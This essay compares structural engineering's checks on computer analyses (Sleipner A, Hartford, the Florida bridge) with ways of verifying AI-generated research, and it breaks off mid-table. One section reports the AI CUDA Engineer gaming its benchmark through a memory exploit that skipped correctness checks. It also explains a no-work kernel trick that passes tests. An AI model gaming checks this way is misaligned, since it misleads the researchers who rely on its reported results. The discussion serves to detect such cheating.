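# What structural engineering's response to analysis failures implies for verifying AI-generated research

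## How engineers check a computer analysis, and what AI-generated research needs checked

Structural engineers work out whether buildings, bridges, towers and platforms can carry their loads. Until about 1980 they usually did this by hand. Since then they have analysed most structures with commercial software and used hand calculation mainly to spot-check the computer, as Robert Dowell and Althaf Shajihan describe in Structure magazine. Software lets engineers analyse shapes that nobody could have handled on paper, but it has also led to failures, either because the analysis was wrong or because people trusted it on a point it could not settle. A well-known case is Sleipner A, a concrete oil platform that sank in a Norwegian fjord in 1991.

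Engineers use four checks to guard against such failures: simple hand calculations, independent models, load tests and attention to physical warnings. AI systems now produce research that also needs checking, and the same four checks might justify trust in it. Few published sources make this comparison, so extending the checks from structures to research is an inference that needs testing. "AI-generated research" here means proofs, code, experiments, analyses or papers for which an AI system did the main work, with or without human direction.

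### From a drawing to a strength check

To analyse a floor beam that spans 8 metres between two walls, an engineer first settles the design load, which is the load the beam must be shown to resist. A building code usually sets it. In this example it is 20 kilonewtons per metre, or roughly the weight of two tonnes on each metre of beam. She then simplifies the geometry by treating the beam as a straight line with a support at each end that holds it up but lets it rotate. Real beams and walls differ from this simplified version, so she has already done some of the modelling before anyone opens a program.

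The engineer next calculates the forces. For a beam, the main one is the bending moment, which measures how strongly the load bends the beam at a given point. With load *w* per metre and span *L*, the largest moment is at the middle of the span and equals *wL*²/8, here 160 kilonewton-metres. A dam or a thick concrete junction has no such simple formula, so engineers use finite element analysis. This computer method divides the structure into small pieces, relates the force on each piece to its deformation, requires neighbouring pieces to fit together and balance, and solves the resulting equations together to find a force or stress for every piece.

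The last step is the strength check, which compares the calculated force with what the beam can bear according to a rule, normally from the code. If the rule gives this beam a strength of 270 kilonewton-metres, the ratio of strength to calculated force, called the safety factor, is about 1.7.

The process can go wrong in three places, and the same beam shows all of them:

1. The model does not represent the structure. Suppose the builder casts a concrete beam solidly into the walls, so that its ends cannot rotate. The largest moment is now at the ends (*wL*²/12, or 107 kilonewton-metres) and bends the beam the opposite way. A beam with all its steel bars along the bottom would crack at the top, near the walls, though nobody made a slip in the arithmetic.
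2. The calculation is inaccurate. Suppose the program splits the beam into three equal pieces and gathers the load at the joints between them. The largest moment comes out at 142, which is 11% too low. With nine pieces it is 158. Commercial software treats a straight beam better than this, but too few pieces in a complicated shape can produce the same sort of error, and the output looks just as finished.
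3. The strength rule is wrong. The figure of 270 may assume that something holds the top edge of the beam in line. A slender steel beam without that restraint can twist and buckle sideways at a much lower moment.

### Verification and validation

Engineers verify an analysis by checking that the calculation was done correctly, and validate it by checking that the calculation describes the real thing. The beam in three pieces fails verification, which an engineer can discover at her desk by comparing 142 with *wL*²/8. The beam with the cast-in ends passes verification but fails validation. To discover that, somebody has to look at the connection, or load the beam and measure how far it sags, since a beam with fixed ends sags only a fifth as far as the model with rotating ends predicts.

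The same distinction applies when an AI system runs an experiment. Suppose an AI agent tries a new training method and reports that it raises a language model's score on a set of exam questions from 78% to 84%. Verification means that a second person reruns the code, gets 84% again, and confirms that the code does what the write-up describes. But if the exam questions were also in the training data, the 84% measures memorization. Rerunning the same code on the same data would still return 84% every time, so only a test with new questions would expose the problem.

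Audits of AI-generated research have so far leaned towards verification. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google system that wrote 86 machine-learning papers on its own. The team checked every paper against its own files. They reran the released code to confirm each reported number, compared the written method line by line with the implementation, and checked that all 1,814 references exist. They also looked for reward hacking, where a system raises its score without doing the intended task, and this check comes closest to validation. The papers passed, and the team calls the results "fully verified and reproducible". That is a fair description in the engineers' sense of "verified", but the checks don't show whether the gains would hold up on other data.

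AI systems are also becoming able to do this kind of verification themselves. In the CORE-Bench test, a model is given the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later.

Both kinds of fault occur in practice. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites independent evaluations of automated research that found execution failures, incorrect numerical claims and hidden methodological problems. The incorrect numbers resemble the beam in three pieces. A hidden flaw in the method is often more like the cast-in ends, because the conclusion can be wrong even if every later step is correct.

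Writers on AI and science often use "verification" to cover both questions. In *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, Cory-Wright uses it for everything from mathematical consistency to clinical trials.

### The four checks and their proposed counterparts

- A hand calculation is a short calculation from basic principles, done without the main computer model, that estimates roughly what the answer should be; its usual counterpart in research is a rough estimate of how large a result could plausibly be.
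- An independent model is a second analysis that other people build, with other assumptions or software, to test the first; the counterpart is a separate re-analysis of the same data or question.
- In a load test, engineers load a finished structure or a full-size part in a controlled way and measure how it responds; the counterpart is a replication, in which somebody runs the experiment afresh.
- A warning sign is an observation that disagrees with the analysis before failure, such as a crack or an excess deflection; the counterpart is attention to anomalies, including results that are too good to be true.

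The first two mostly compare one piece of reasoning with another. They can catch a bad model if the second person happens to idealise the structure differently, but that person may also repeat the original assumption. A load test or a crack provides evidence from the structure itself.

Engineers have already begun to use the first two on AI output. Dowell and Shajihan gave ChatGPT, running GPT-5, sketches of five statically indeterminate structures, which cannot be solved from the balance of forces alone, and ran each problem three separate times. The model wrote and ran its own Python program. It sometimes got the right result but was often wrong, even on problems it had solved in another attempt. Where its answer differed from the hand calculation, they worked the problem by a second hand method to determine which answer was right. GPT-5 has since been superseded, so the error rate is out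 of date, but the procedure is still instructive. It depended on each problem having one correct answer that two different hand methods could reach.

*Calculation models*, guidance on language models from the Institution of Structural Engineers, a British professional body, recommends simplified checks to confirm analysis results. For the more demanding categories of check on road structures, it also requires the people, process and tools to be independent. The designer must record which language model they used, and the checker must not use the same one or any tool built on it. Many companies' in-house tools are wrappers around the same few commercial models, so a designer and a checker could use differently branded products with the same blind spots. Their supposedly independent analyses could then contain a shared error, a mistake that appears in both for the same underlying reason. Changing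 the model removes one obvious source of shared errors, but it doesn't guarantee that the two models fail on different problems.

### Four types of research, by how one can check them

Cory-Wright points out that physics, biology and medicine test claims in different ways and that no single framework covers them all. For a comparison with structural engineering, sorting claims by the available check is more useful than sorting them by field. Four types of check cover most claims.

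Formal proofs are the easiest results to check, because a small trusted program can verify every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they think it means. That is a validation question, but it is usually much smaller than the question of whether the proof is correct.

Some AI-generated research produces code whose performance can be measured, such as a faster algorithm or a model that scores higher on a benchmark. Other people can run the code and measure the result. ScientistTwo's work is mostly of this type. Its makers took 107 problems from recent papers, and the system beat the best human result on 86 of them, with an average relative improvement of 25.2%. But the score may not reflect the ability that people care about. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) also warn in their survey, *AI for Auto-Research*, that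 code can run without errors while implementing the wrong algorithm.

Empirical papers make claims that go beyond their data, such as how a kind of model learns or whether a treatment works. Rerunning the analysis repeats the original choices about what to measure and what to leave out, so testing the claim requires new data. Collecting it may take an afternoon of computing or a clinical trial lasting several years.

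Conceptual arguments and proposals are the hardest to check. One human-written example is *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, in which Ma (2026) argues that researchers should publish a "blueprint" graph with each paper that links every claim to its evidence and assumptions. A reader can try the prototype and look for gaps in the argument, but only wide use could show whether science would work better with blueprints. According to Ma, checking any paper requires the reader to identify the central claims, locate the evidence for each, recover unstated assumptions, check that the evidence supports the claims, judge whether the methods suit the question, and keep track of the limitations. Ma notes that papers outside mathematics carry no formal proof obligation that would spare the reader this work.

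Many papers mix the types, with a theorem in one section, a benchmark in the next and a claim about importance at the end. Checking one part provides little evidence about the others. Kong and colleagues find that AI systems do best on structured, externally checkable tasks and much worse on open-ended ones that need novelty or scientific judgment. If that is right, errors are probably most common in the work that is hardest to check.

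### How much AI-generated research exists

In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic estimated that its model, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from 1% in March, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL. AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research, and Claude did not operate fully autonomously in any part of the measured work. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

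METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers cannot repeat the analysis.

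Fully automated papers are easier to count. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that picks an idea, runs the experiments and writes the manuscript. Its makers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference in 2025, and reviewers accepted one. The workshop accepts 70% of submissions, and Clune called the papers "okay but not great" in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*. He put the cost at around $140 and the time at 15 hours. The Autoscience Institute said its system had got papers into workshops earlier. The company Intology announced a paper in the main proceedings of a leading language-processing conference, though people had verified its results before submission.

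The number of AI-generated papers has grown faster than this short list of acceptances suggests. Kong and colleagues report that a system called FARS produced 100 papers in 228 hours. *FARS* (2026) reports 282 expert reviews of 140 papers, and the human experts rated them markedly lower than an automated reviewer did. ScientistTwo's papers average 5.7 out of 10 from that same automated reviewer, against 2.29 for 71 papers by the original AI Scientist, a large improvement in about two years. Given the FARS result, human experts would probably score ScientistTwo's papers lower than 5.7.

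### When a check carries over

A structural engineering check carries over to AI-generated research if passing it gives a reader about as much reason to rely on the result as it gives an engineer to rely on a structure. One can measure part of this by planting errors and counting the share that a check finds, called its checking efficiency, and by counting how often a second analysis repeats the first one's mistakes. A check that finds few errors, or repeats most of them, does not carry over, even if it closely resembles the engineering version.

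Passing a check is harder to define for research than for a bridge. A bridge has a design load, and engineers can compare its behaviour under a known load with a prediction. Many research claims have no agreed number to meet, and no quick test that would settle the matter regardless of the author's reputation or reasoning. A rough estimate might be enough to reject an absurd result but give almost no reason to believe one that passes. So an engineering check could help reject research claims but not help accept them, or work for code but not for proposals.

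The effort a check takes also matters. Ma argues that a field can filter its literature only while the effort of checking one paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within what its members can put in. An independent re-analysis that takes an expert a week may be excellent, but a single system producing a new paper every 2.3 hours would produce about 70 more in that week.

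## Failure investigations: when a simple calculation would have shown the error

A hand calculation usually takes the least effort of the four checks. Engineers who studied the loss of the Sleipner A platform concluded, correctly, that a short one would have exposed the mistake behind it. It is less certain that the calculation would have saved the platform, for reasons that matter when using rough estimates to check research.

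### How the platform sank

Sleipner A was a Condeep, a hollow concrete base that stands on the sea floor and supports the deck of an oil or gas platform. Its builder, Norwegian Contractors, had already completed eleven, and this one was fairly small. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) describes a cluster of 24 cells, four of which continued upwards as shafts to a height of 110 metres. The cells had round outer walls and straight inner walls, and where the inner walls met they left 32 small triangular gaps, called tricells. The tricells were open at the top, so they filled with seawater as soon as the tops of the cells went under. The water then pressed on walls that could have little or no pressure on the other side.

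On the morning of 23 August 1991, a crew was lowering the base into Gandsfjorden, near Stavanger, to prepare it for its deck. During this operation a Condeep sits about 20 metres deeper than it will in use, so its walls face their highest pressure. At 05:49, with about 5 metres still to go, the crew heard a loud bang, then two smaller ones. Industriminne Draugen's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), a history of another platform under construction at the time, puts the leak at almost 1,000 tonnes of water a minute, far more than the pumps could handle. The base sank about 18 minutes later and imploded on the way down. All 22 people on board escaped. The total loss was about $700 million.

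### Too little load and too much strength

One of the tricell walls had failed in shear, the force that pushes one part of a wall past the part next to it. In a wall under even pressure, shear is largest at the ends. Concrete can carry some shear on its own, and where that isn't enough, engineers add stirrups, thin steel bars that run through the thickness of the wall. The stirrups in the tricell walls stopped just below where this one broke.

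The designers left them out there because two errors made the wall seem safer than it was. Their finite element analysis greatly underestimated the shear at the wall ends, and their strength rule greatly overestimated the wall's resistance. The rule, from the 1977 Norwegian concrete code, exaggerated how much shear strength a wall gains from lengthwise compression. In terms of the floor-beam example, Sleipner had an inaccurate calculation and a wrong strength rule at the same spot.

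Collins and his co-authors express the mismatch in heads of water. A head is the depth of water that would produce a given pressure.

| Head of water | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 62 m | Failure according to an analysis at the University of Toronto, after the accident |
| 65 m | Actual failure (estimated) |
| 70 m | What the wall had to resist safely |
| 105 m | The same 70 m with a safety factor of 1.5 |
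| 120 m | Failure according to the code's strength rule |

The Toronto figure is impressively close, and it came from the first computer run. But Collins and Vecchio, who did the analysis, already knew roughly what the answer had to be, and their client was the firm that had designed the structure. A prediction made before the accident would be stronger evidence. Full-scale tests of wall sections are also better evidence, and they confirmed the cause the investigators had found.

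The designers could not have made everything thicker, because a Condeep with heavy walls will not float properly. They worked with low safety factors and specified the outer cell walls at 490 millimetres instead of 500, which Collins and his co-authors take as a sign of how precise everyone thought the design was. The missing steel, however, was a small item. According to the same Toronto analyses, the wall could have resisted about 20 metres more water if the stirrups had continued upwards. With a capacity of roughly 85 metres, it would still have fallen short of 105 but would have survived that morning.

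### The estimate by hand

NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), an exercise from an association for engineering simulation, works out the shear for a simplified tricell. Its numbers correspond to a wall that spans 5 metres, and the calculation goes like this:

1. Take a horizontal strip of the wall, one metre high. It behaves as a beam that spans 5 metres between two corners, with water pushing evenly along it.
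2. Set the pressure to 1 newton per square metre. The total push on the strip is then 5 newtons.
3. The wall and the load are symmetrical, so each end carries half. The shear at each end is 2.5 newtons.
4. Scale up to the real pressure. Each metre of depth adds about 10 kilonewtons per square metre, so a head of 70 metres gives 700. The shear is 2.5 × 700 = 1,750 kilonewtons, about the weight of 180 tonnes.

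These steps don't depend on the stiffness of the wall or its corners, so the shear value is exact for this geometry. The bending moment is less certain. The fixed-end formula from the floor beam, *wL*²/12, gives 2.083 newton-metres at unit pressure, but the corners rotate slightly, and a detailed model gives about seven-eighths of that value. An engineer who used the hand figure would have erred on the safe side.

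Accounts differ slightly on how low the computer's shear was. Statoil, the state oil company in charge of the project, announced in October 1991 that it was only 53% of the correct value, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991). That makes it 47% too low. NAFEMS gives 45%. Ger Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, a study of the design process by a researcher in technology studies, gives 43%, which he draws from a recalculation by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. Applied to the simplified wall, those percentages give the following:

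| Whose figure | Shortfall | Shear at unit pressure | Shear at 70 m of water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand estimate | none | 2.5 N | 1,750 kN |
| Wackers, from SINTEF | 43% | about 1.4 N | about 1,000 kN |
| NAFEMS | 45% | about 1.4 N | about 960 kN |
| Statoil | 47% | about 1.3 N | about 930 kN |

The disagreement makes no practical difference, because the hand estimate is at least 1.75 times the computer's value whichever of the three figures is used. A 10% error in the span would change the estimate by only 10%.

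The NAFEMS exercise also shows how a respectable program can get such a simple quantity wrong. For the type of element used, the program calculates stress at one point in the middle of each element. The shear stress there equals the average across the wall at that section when the element is rectangular, but not when it is skewed. With a distorted mesh like Sleipner's, the shear was off by 48% at the element's midpoint, and by 62% if an engineer took that result as the shear at the wall's end. The forces at the element corners balance the applied load even in a coarse mesh, so an engineer could have got the right shear from a poor model by adding up those forces.

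Barry (2013), in *The Loss of the Sleipner A Platform*, adds that the analysts fitted a parabola to the midpoint values and extended it to the ends of the wall, although shear under uniform pressure follows a straight line. This detail needs some caution because the source is an undergraduate paper with minor errors elsewhere, but it fits the rest of the account.

The estimate would have shown that the computer's shear was wrong, but not, by itself, that the wall was too weak. To show that, an engineer must compare the shear with the wall's strength, and the code's rule for strength was also wrong. If the rule gives 120 metres even with the correct shear, as the account by Collins and his co-authors implies, then a designer who corrected the shear and followed the code would have found the wall good for 120 metres when only 105 was required, and could have passed it. Statoil's investigators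 reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. They held that correct forces would not have led to a correct design, because the joint between the walls needed its own detailed analysis, which nobody did.

Correcting the shear might well still have led somebody to check the wall more closely. With only about half the true shear, the same rule would have put failure somewhere beyond 200 metres, about twice the required 105, so nobody had a reason to look at the wall. With the correct shear, the rule would have put failure at 120 metres, a small apparent margin for a wall without stirrups. But this is a guess about how people would have behaved, and the arithmetic can't settle it.

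### Why the existing checks passed it

Norwegian Contractors had a quality assurance manual written to national standards, and Statoil audited the procedures, demanded changes and then approved them. Statoil wanted its own staff to spend fewer hours on reviews than they had on earlier platforms, so it gave the contractor more of the responsibility. Collins and his co-authors call the procedures expensive and very formal, and note that they did not detect the design errors.

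Norwegian rules required an independent verifier, and an outside company, Veritec, filled that role. Veritec had run the main analysis on previous Condeeps, but on this one it reviewed only the documents that Statoil selected. It still expressed concern in its reports that long, narrow elements could make the results inaccurate, and this was relevant to the model that failed.

The design team responded to the concern by ordering a special review. Two consultants checked every skewed element and proposed reshaping several, including some in the domes on top of the cells, but they left the tricell elements unchanged. According to Wackers, the team had two reasons for this. The software's handbook said that results were generally good up to a skew of 45 degrees, and the tricell elements deviated by 13 and 26 degrees. Reviewers had also approved similar elements in the domes of an earlier platform,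 Gullfaks C. But the handbook's limit applied to angles, and Veritec had asked about length. A review of element shapes can also approve a mesh without anyone comparing its output with the load on the wall.

An earlier design change had also made the mesh coarser. The designers found that the tricell walls were too long for their thickness, so they filled in the sharp corners with concrete, which shortened the span and added little weight. Colleagues thought this was a smart solution, but it also cut the number of elements across the wall from six to four, which nobody expected to affect the accuracy.

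The printed analysis report gave reviewers graphs of only selected typical details and load cases. Many of the results went directly to the engineering firm, Olav Olsen, as digital data, which its software used to determine where the concrete needed steel. The Statoil team later found that the results had received few independent evaluations and that there had been too little control over the separate steps.

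Engineers on the project did make manual checks. The software analyzed several thousand locations under several hundred load cases and identified critical ones for them to check by hand. Because the analysis underestimated the shear at the ends of the tricell walls and overestimated their strength, it never identified them as critical. The engineers were in effect using the analysis to choose where to check it, so an error large enough to hide a weak wall would also keep that wall from being checked by hand.

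### The replacement

Statoil had contracts to deliver gas from 1 October 1993, and each day of lost production might cost $1 million. Finding and correcting the flaws in the software would take a long time, so the designers went back to the slide-rule methods used for the first Condeeps twenty years earlier. According to Collins and his co-authors, by the time new computer results arrived, the designers had designed the whole structure by hand and the contractor had built most of it. The new base received its deck on 29 April 1993.

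Wackers gives a slightly different account, in which the second base followed the original design in outline, with thicker walls and better tricell corners, and the engineers used manual calculations to check the global analysis. They also ran full-scale tests before each new stage of loading. The accounts don't quite agree on whether hand methods produced the design or checked it. Either way, the success of the second base is only modest evidence for hand calculation, because its builders also used much more steel. Barry reports that the new joint was 70% stronger in tests.

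The accident exposed the same fault in another structure. Norwegian Contractors was building a base for Shell's Draugen field, and told Shell on the day of the sinking that the tricells were probably too weak and that the consultant had made the same error on Draugen. Shell stopped work and commissioned in-house and outside analyses. After about three months, the analyses gave the same answers as the contractor's model trials, and construction resumed. Shell's manager for the base told Industriminne Draugen that from then on he had independent experts test all the important conclusions. There is little reason to think anyone would have caught the error on Draugen in time without the sinking.

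*Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (Ivar, 1997) summarizes SINTEF's advice to the profession, which included teaching more basic structural mechanics and coordinating the preliminary design more closely with the big computer analysis. SINTEF also recommended that commercial software automatically warn users when a model risks this kind of error.

### Was the error easy to see?

A professor in Trondheim told Wackers that any second-year student with a slide rule would have seen that the results couldn't be right. Wackers strongly disagrees. He concludes that there was "no error" in the design work as the engineers experienced it. No fixed rule banned the skewed elements, and choosing a mesh always takes judgment. Competent people saw each change from earlier platforms as harmless or an improvement, and each change passed several reviews. Some of these choices became errors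 only after the sinking, when investigators knew that something had failed and went looking for it.

He also gives reasons to distrust the standard account. Statoil needed to find a local, correctable fault quickly so that it could rebuild, and lawyers had decided early on to pursue only Norwegian Contractors for damages. Statoil and the lawyers therefore both had reason to prefer an account in which one design team made one mistake. Even the contractor's own investigators began by considering many possible causes. A senior engineer, Bernt Jakobsen, recalled that he recognized the problem when someone showed him the geometry and details of the tricells. Nobody reviewing the whole platform had been pointed to the tricells in that way.

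Wackers is persuasive about the mesh. The team examined the skewed elements, using the handbooks it had, and reached a defensible answer that turned out to be wrong. But Wackers can call this "no error" only if an error means breaking an established rule. In early 1989 the computed shear already did not balance the water pressure on the wall, whatever anyone believed about it. The hand estimate uses the span and the depth, which the designers had, and requires no knowledge of the accident.

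The engineers who say that the error was obvious understate the difficulty. Checking one wall is trivial, but they know which wall to check only in hindsight, and the designers would have had to pick it out of several thousand locations. Even so, the designers had some grounds for picking it. Tricell corners had cracked on the Statfjord A platform in the 1970s, and Norwegian Contractors had changed the corners' geometry and reinforcement in response. Veritec had also questioned the elements. Wackers reports both facts, even though his sources lean towards the designers, since they include interviews with them and a report that the team wrote in 1995 to answer the accusations.

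His objection changes how engineers should use hand calculation, but they should still use it. They should make estimates for every main type of member before anyone reads the computer's output. That would have included this wall, which they would probably have missed by making estimates only where something looked suspicious. The work would be manageable, since Sleipner's 32 tricells were variations on one shape.

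### The AI CUDA Engineer

A comparable failure in AI-generated research came to light within days and cost far less. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system of language models that writes kernels, the small programs that carry out the basic arithmetic of machine learning on a graphics chip. The company claimed the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the same operations in PyTorch, a standard software library. *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana's paper on the system, described the published collection of kernels as a "verified" dataset.

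Outsiders ran the code and got very different results. One found that a kernel was three times slower than the ordinary version. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, traced the problem to a subtle bug in the testing code, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*, a repost of a news report. He said Sakana's team should have stopped to think when two runs of its benchmark gave wildly different results.

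Sakana published an explanation the same week, which *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reproduces. The company wrote that "the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The system had also found other ways around the benchmark's tasks. Jack Clark (2025) wrote in *Import AI 401* that it had "marked its own homework". Sakana apologized, tightened its tests and promised to revise the paper and its results.

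*KernelBench v0.1*, Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to the benchmark that Sakana had used, describes a very simple trick of this sort, in which the kernel does no work at all. The test program runs a trusted reference version and then reads the kernel's answer from the same region of memory. If the kernel leaves that memory alone, the program finds the reference's correct answer there, so the kernel passes and also looks extremely fast.

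Arithmetic can catch many of these cases, because a chip can perform only so many operations per second and move only so much data. The Stanford lab works through the multiplication of two 4096 × 4096 matrices on an Nvidia H100 chip, with numbers that take two bytes each:

1. The multiplication needs 2 × 4096³ operations, or about 137 billion.
2. The chip can do at most about 990 trillion operations of this kind per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds.
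3. The chip must read two matrices and write one, about 96 megabytes in all. At 3.35 terabytes per second, that takes at least 0.029 milliseconds.
4. The larger of the two times is the floor. If a kernel finishes in less than 0.138 milliseconds, something is wrong.

The same reasoning applies to Sakana's headline claim. A speed-up cannot exceed the old running time divided by the floor. For a kernel to be 100 times faster, PyTorch must have been using no more than 1% of what the chip could do, and for 10 times, no more than 10%. Suppose PyTorch does the multiplication above in 0.2 milliseconds. Then no kernel that does the same work can be more than about 1.4 times faster. A tenfold gain would mean a time of 0.02 milliseconds, about seven times faster than the chip allows. Gains of 100 times are possible where the old code is very wasteful, but anyone who had done this calculation would have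 wanted to know why PyTorch was so inefficient.

As far as the published accounts show, people caught the fault by running the kernels, not this way. Wackers's objection applies here too, since Beyer's remark about the two benchmark runs came after others had found the slowdown. But the method, which performance engineers call the roofline model, dates from 2009 and was hardly obscure in 2025. In the form given in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026), a kernel's speed cannot exceed the smaller of two numbers: the chip's peak rate of arithmetic, and the chip's memory bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations the kernel performs per byte it moves.

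The runtime floor has a weakness similar to the one at Sleipner. It detects cheating only if a kernel finishes faster than the required computation possibly could. In the original benchmark, dozens of tasks took only microseconds (one took 0.013 milliseconds), so the time needed to start a kernel could far exceed the time spent computing. A kernel that did nothing on such a task might still take longer than the floor. The Stanford lab has since enlarged the tasks so that most take between 1 and 15 milliseconds.

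### What has changed since

Sakana revised its work. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) states that existing benchmarks contain loopholes that a system can exploit, and offers a new benchmark with more varied tests. It still reports kernels that beat PyTorch, but the abstract no longer includes the claim of a hundredfold gain.

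Hardware limits have become a regular part of kernel testing. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) scores kernels by how close they come to the chip's limit, on 235 problems from 124 AI models, so slow comparison software can no longer make a kernel look good. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), Hari, Balaji and colleagues at Nvidia use the shortest run time the hardware allows to flag kernels that run impossibly fast. They also give a reviewing language model a description of the work each kernel should do. They found that without these checks, the reported speed-ups would have been inflated by a factor of up to 1.9. That is about the size of the error in Sleipner's shear, and it is much harder to notice than a claimed 100-fold speed-up.

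Tests with hidden inputs serve a different purpose. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) ran seven leading models through strict tests of this kind and concluded that such tests are essential to prevent cheating. It also found that 28% of the best model's kernels increased peak memory use, which no limit on running time would reveal.

Coding agents can write fast CUDA kernels. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a first place in a contest with 245 submissions, using kernels in which agents had written every line. The limit on what the chip can do is still a good reason to doubt Sakana's numbers, but the belief that AI can't write such kernels was never a good reason and is a worse one now.

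### When a research claim allows a rough estimate

Statics allowed only one value for the shear in Sleipner's wall. Research claims can rarely be checked against a single correct value. More often, as with the chip, there is only an upper or lower limit, and an estimate can only rule out results beyond it.

Limits of this kind are fairly common when the result is a number. Take the AI agent in the earlier example that raised a test score from 78% to 84%. If the test had 200 questions, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two such scores by about 4 points, so a gain of 6 is weak evidence of improvement. With 2,000 questions, the typical shift is just over 1 point, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the gain. A reader can work this out in a minute. A reader can also reject a reported score of 84.3% on the 200-question test, because each question is worth half a point.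 In medicine, a treatment can't prevent more deaths than would have occurred without it. If the test questions had been in the agent's training data, however, none of these calculations would reveal it.

For a mathematical claim, the nearest equivalent to a simple calculation is to try small cases. One failure is enough to refute a general formula, although even a hundred successes don't prove it. For a claim that some new mechanism explains how models learn, there may be no prior reason to expect an effect of a particular size, so there is nothing to compare the result with. Conceptual arguments and proposals usually contain no numbers to check.

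Estimates also rest on assumptions that a real discovery might overturn. The figure of 2 × 4096³ operations assumes the standard way of multiplying matrices, and mathematicians have known since 1969 that fewer are enough. A kernel that ran faster than this count allows could in principle be using a better algorithm, although it would still have to read its inputs and write its output. So a result that contradicts a rough estimate needs an explanation, usually a mistake or a cheat but occasionally a discovery.

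Most claims in AI-generated research will never come near such a limit. For example, a hand calculation can do little to check ScientistTwo's average gain of 25.2%, because a gain of that size is equally plausible whether the work is sound or the system tuned its method to the test data.

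## Case reports of warnings: deflections, cracks and results that do not fit

An error that no hand calculation has caught may still produce warning signs. Before two well-documented collapses, people measured or photographed such signs, reported them to the designers, and kept working.

### The Hartford roof

The Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut was an arena with a steel roof measuring 91 by 110 metres. The roof was a space frame, a three-dimensional lattice of bars, resting on four pylons. The designers had departed from standard practice in several ways to save money, so they used what was then advanced software to confirm that the roof was safe. The software predicted that the middle would sag by 330 millimetres and the corners would rise by 150. *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) reports these figures, drawing on the official investigation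 by the engineering firm Lev Zetlin Associates.

Workers assembled the frame on the ground, where the inspection agency found that some joints had already moved too far. The agency told the engineers, but nothing happened. After jacks lifted the frame into place, a second measurement showed twice the predicted deflection. According to Engineers Ireland's *Hartford stadium collapse*, the designers replied that such differences had to be expected, given the simplifying assumptions in the calculations. Then the subcontractor for the outer panels found that his supports didn't fit the distorted frame. The project manager told him to deal with it or be held responsible for the delay, so he cut some supports, remade others and installed the panels.

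The roof was complete in January 1973. It fell at 4:19 a.m. on 18 January 1978, during the heaviest snowstorm since its completion and a few hours after 5,000 basketball fans had gone home. The load that night was 66 to 73 pounds per square foot, about half the 140 it should have been able to carry.

The designers had assumed the frame weighed 18 pounds per square foot, but the true figure was 23. Deflection in an elastic structure is proportional to load, so the extra weight would have increased the sag by 28%, which explains part of the doubling. If the prediction and the measurement refer to the same stage of construction, the frame would also have to be about a third less stiff than the computer model, which is a large discrepancy to attribute to simplifying assumptions.

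The computer model left out the intermediate bars that should have braced the top layer halfway along each member. In the real roof, these bars braced the layer poorly, and the outermost members had 9.14 metres between braces instead of 4.57. The load at which a slender bar buckles falls with the square of its unbraced length, so doubling the length cuts that load to a quarter. Lev Zetlin's investigators calculated an overload of 852% for the members along the east and west edges.

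The doubled sag revealed none of this, because sag depends on the stiffness of the whole roof and not on the stability of one bar. The designers could learn from the measurement that their model was wrong, but not what would break. A construction photograph came closer to showing that, because two members in the top layer are plainly bowed in it. The investigators thought this should have alarmed any inspector who understood the structure, but the construction manager had refused to hire a structural engineer for the site, calling it a waste of money. Other investigators blamed twisting of the bars or a faulty weld at the scoreboard, so the exact trigger is in dispute.

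### The Florida bridge

The second collapse is much better documented. On 15 March 2018, an unfinished concrete footbridge at Florida International University in Miami fell onto a busy road, killing one worker and five people in vehicles. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019).

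The bridge broke at the joint where its northernmost diagonal met the deck. The design firm, FIGG, had calculated about half the true force on this joint and overestimated its resistance, the same two errors as at Sleipner. FIGG's own computer models had produced more reasonable values for the force, but the designers disregarded them. An outside firm, Louis Berger, reviewed the design but didn't check the joints or the separate stages of construction, so it never examined the main span standing alone on its piers, as it was when it fell. Its reviewer recognised that he should have checked both the joints and the stages, but said he had too little time and money.

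Cracks appeared at the joint as soon as the span had to carry its own weight:

| Date in 2018 | What people observed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
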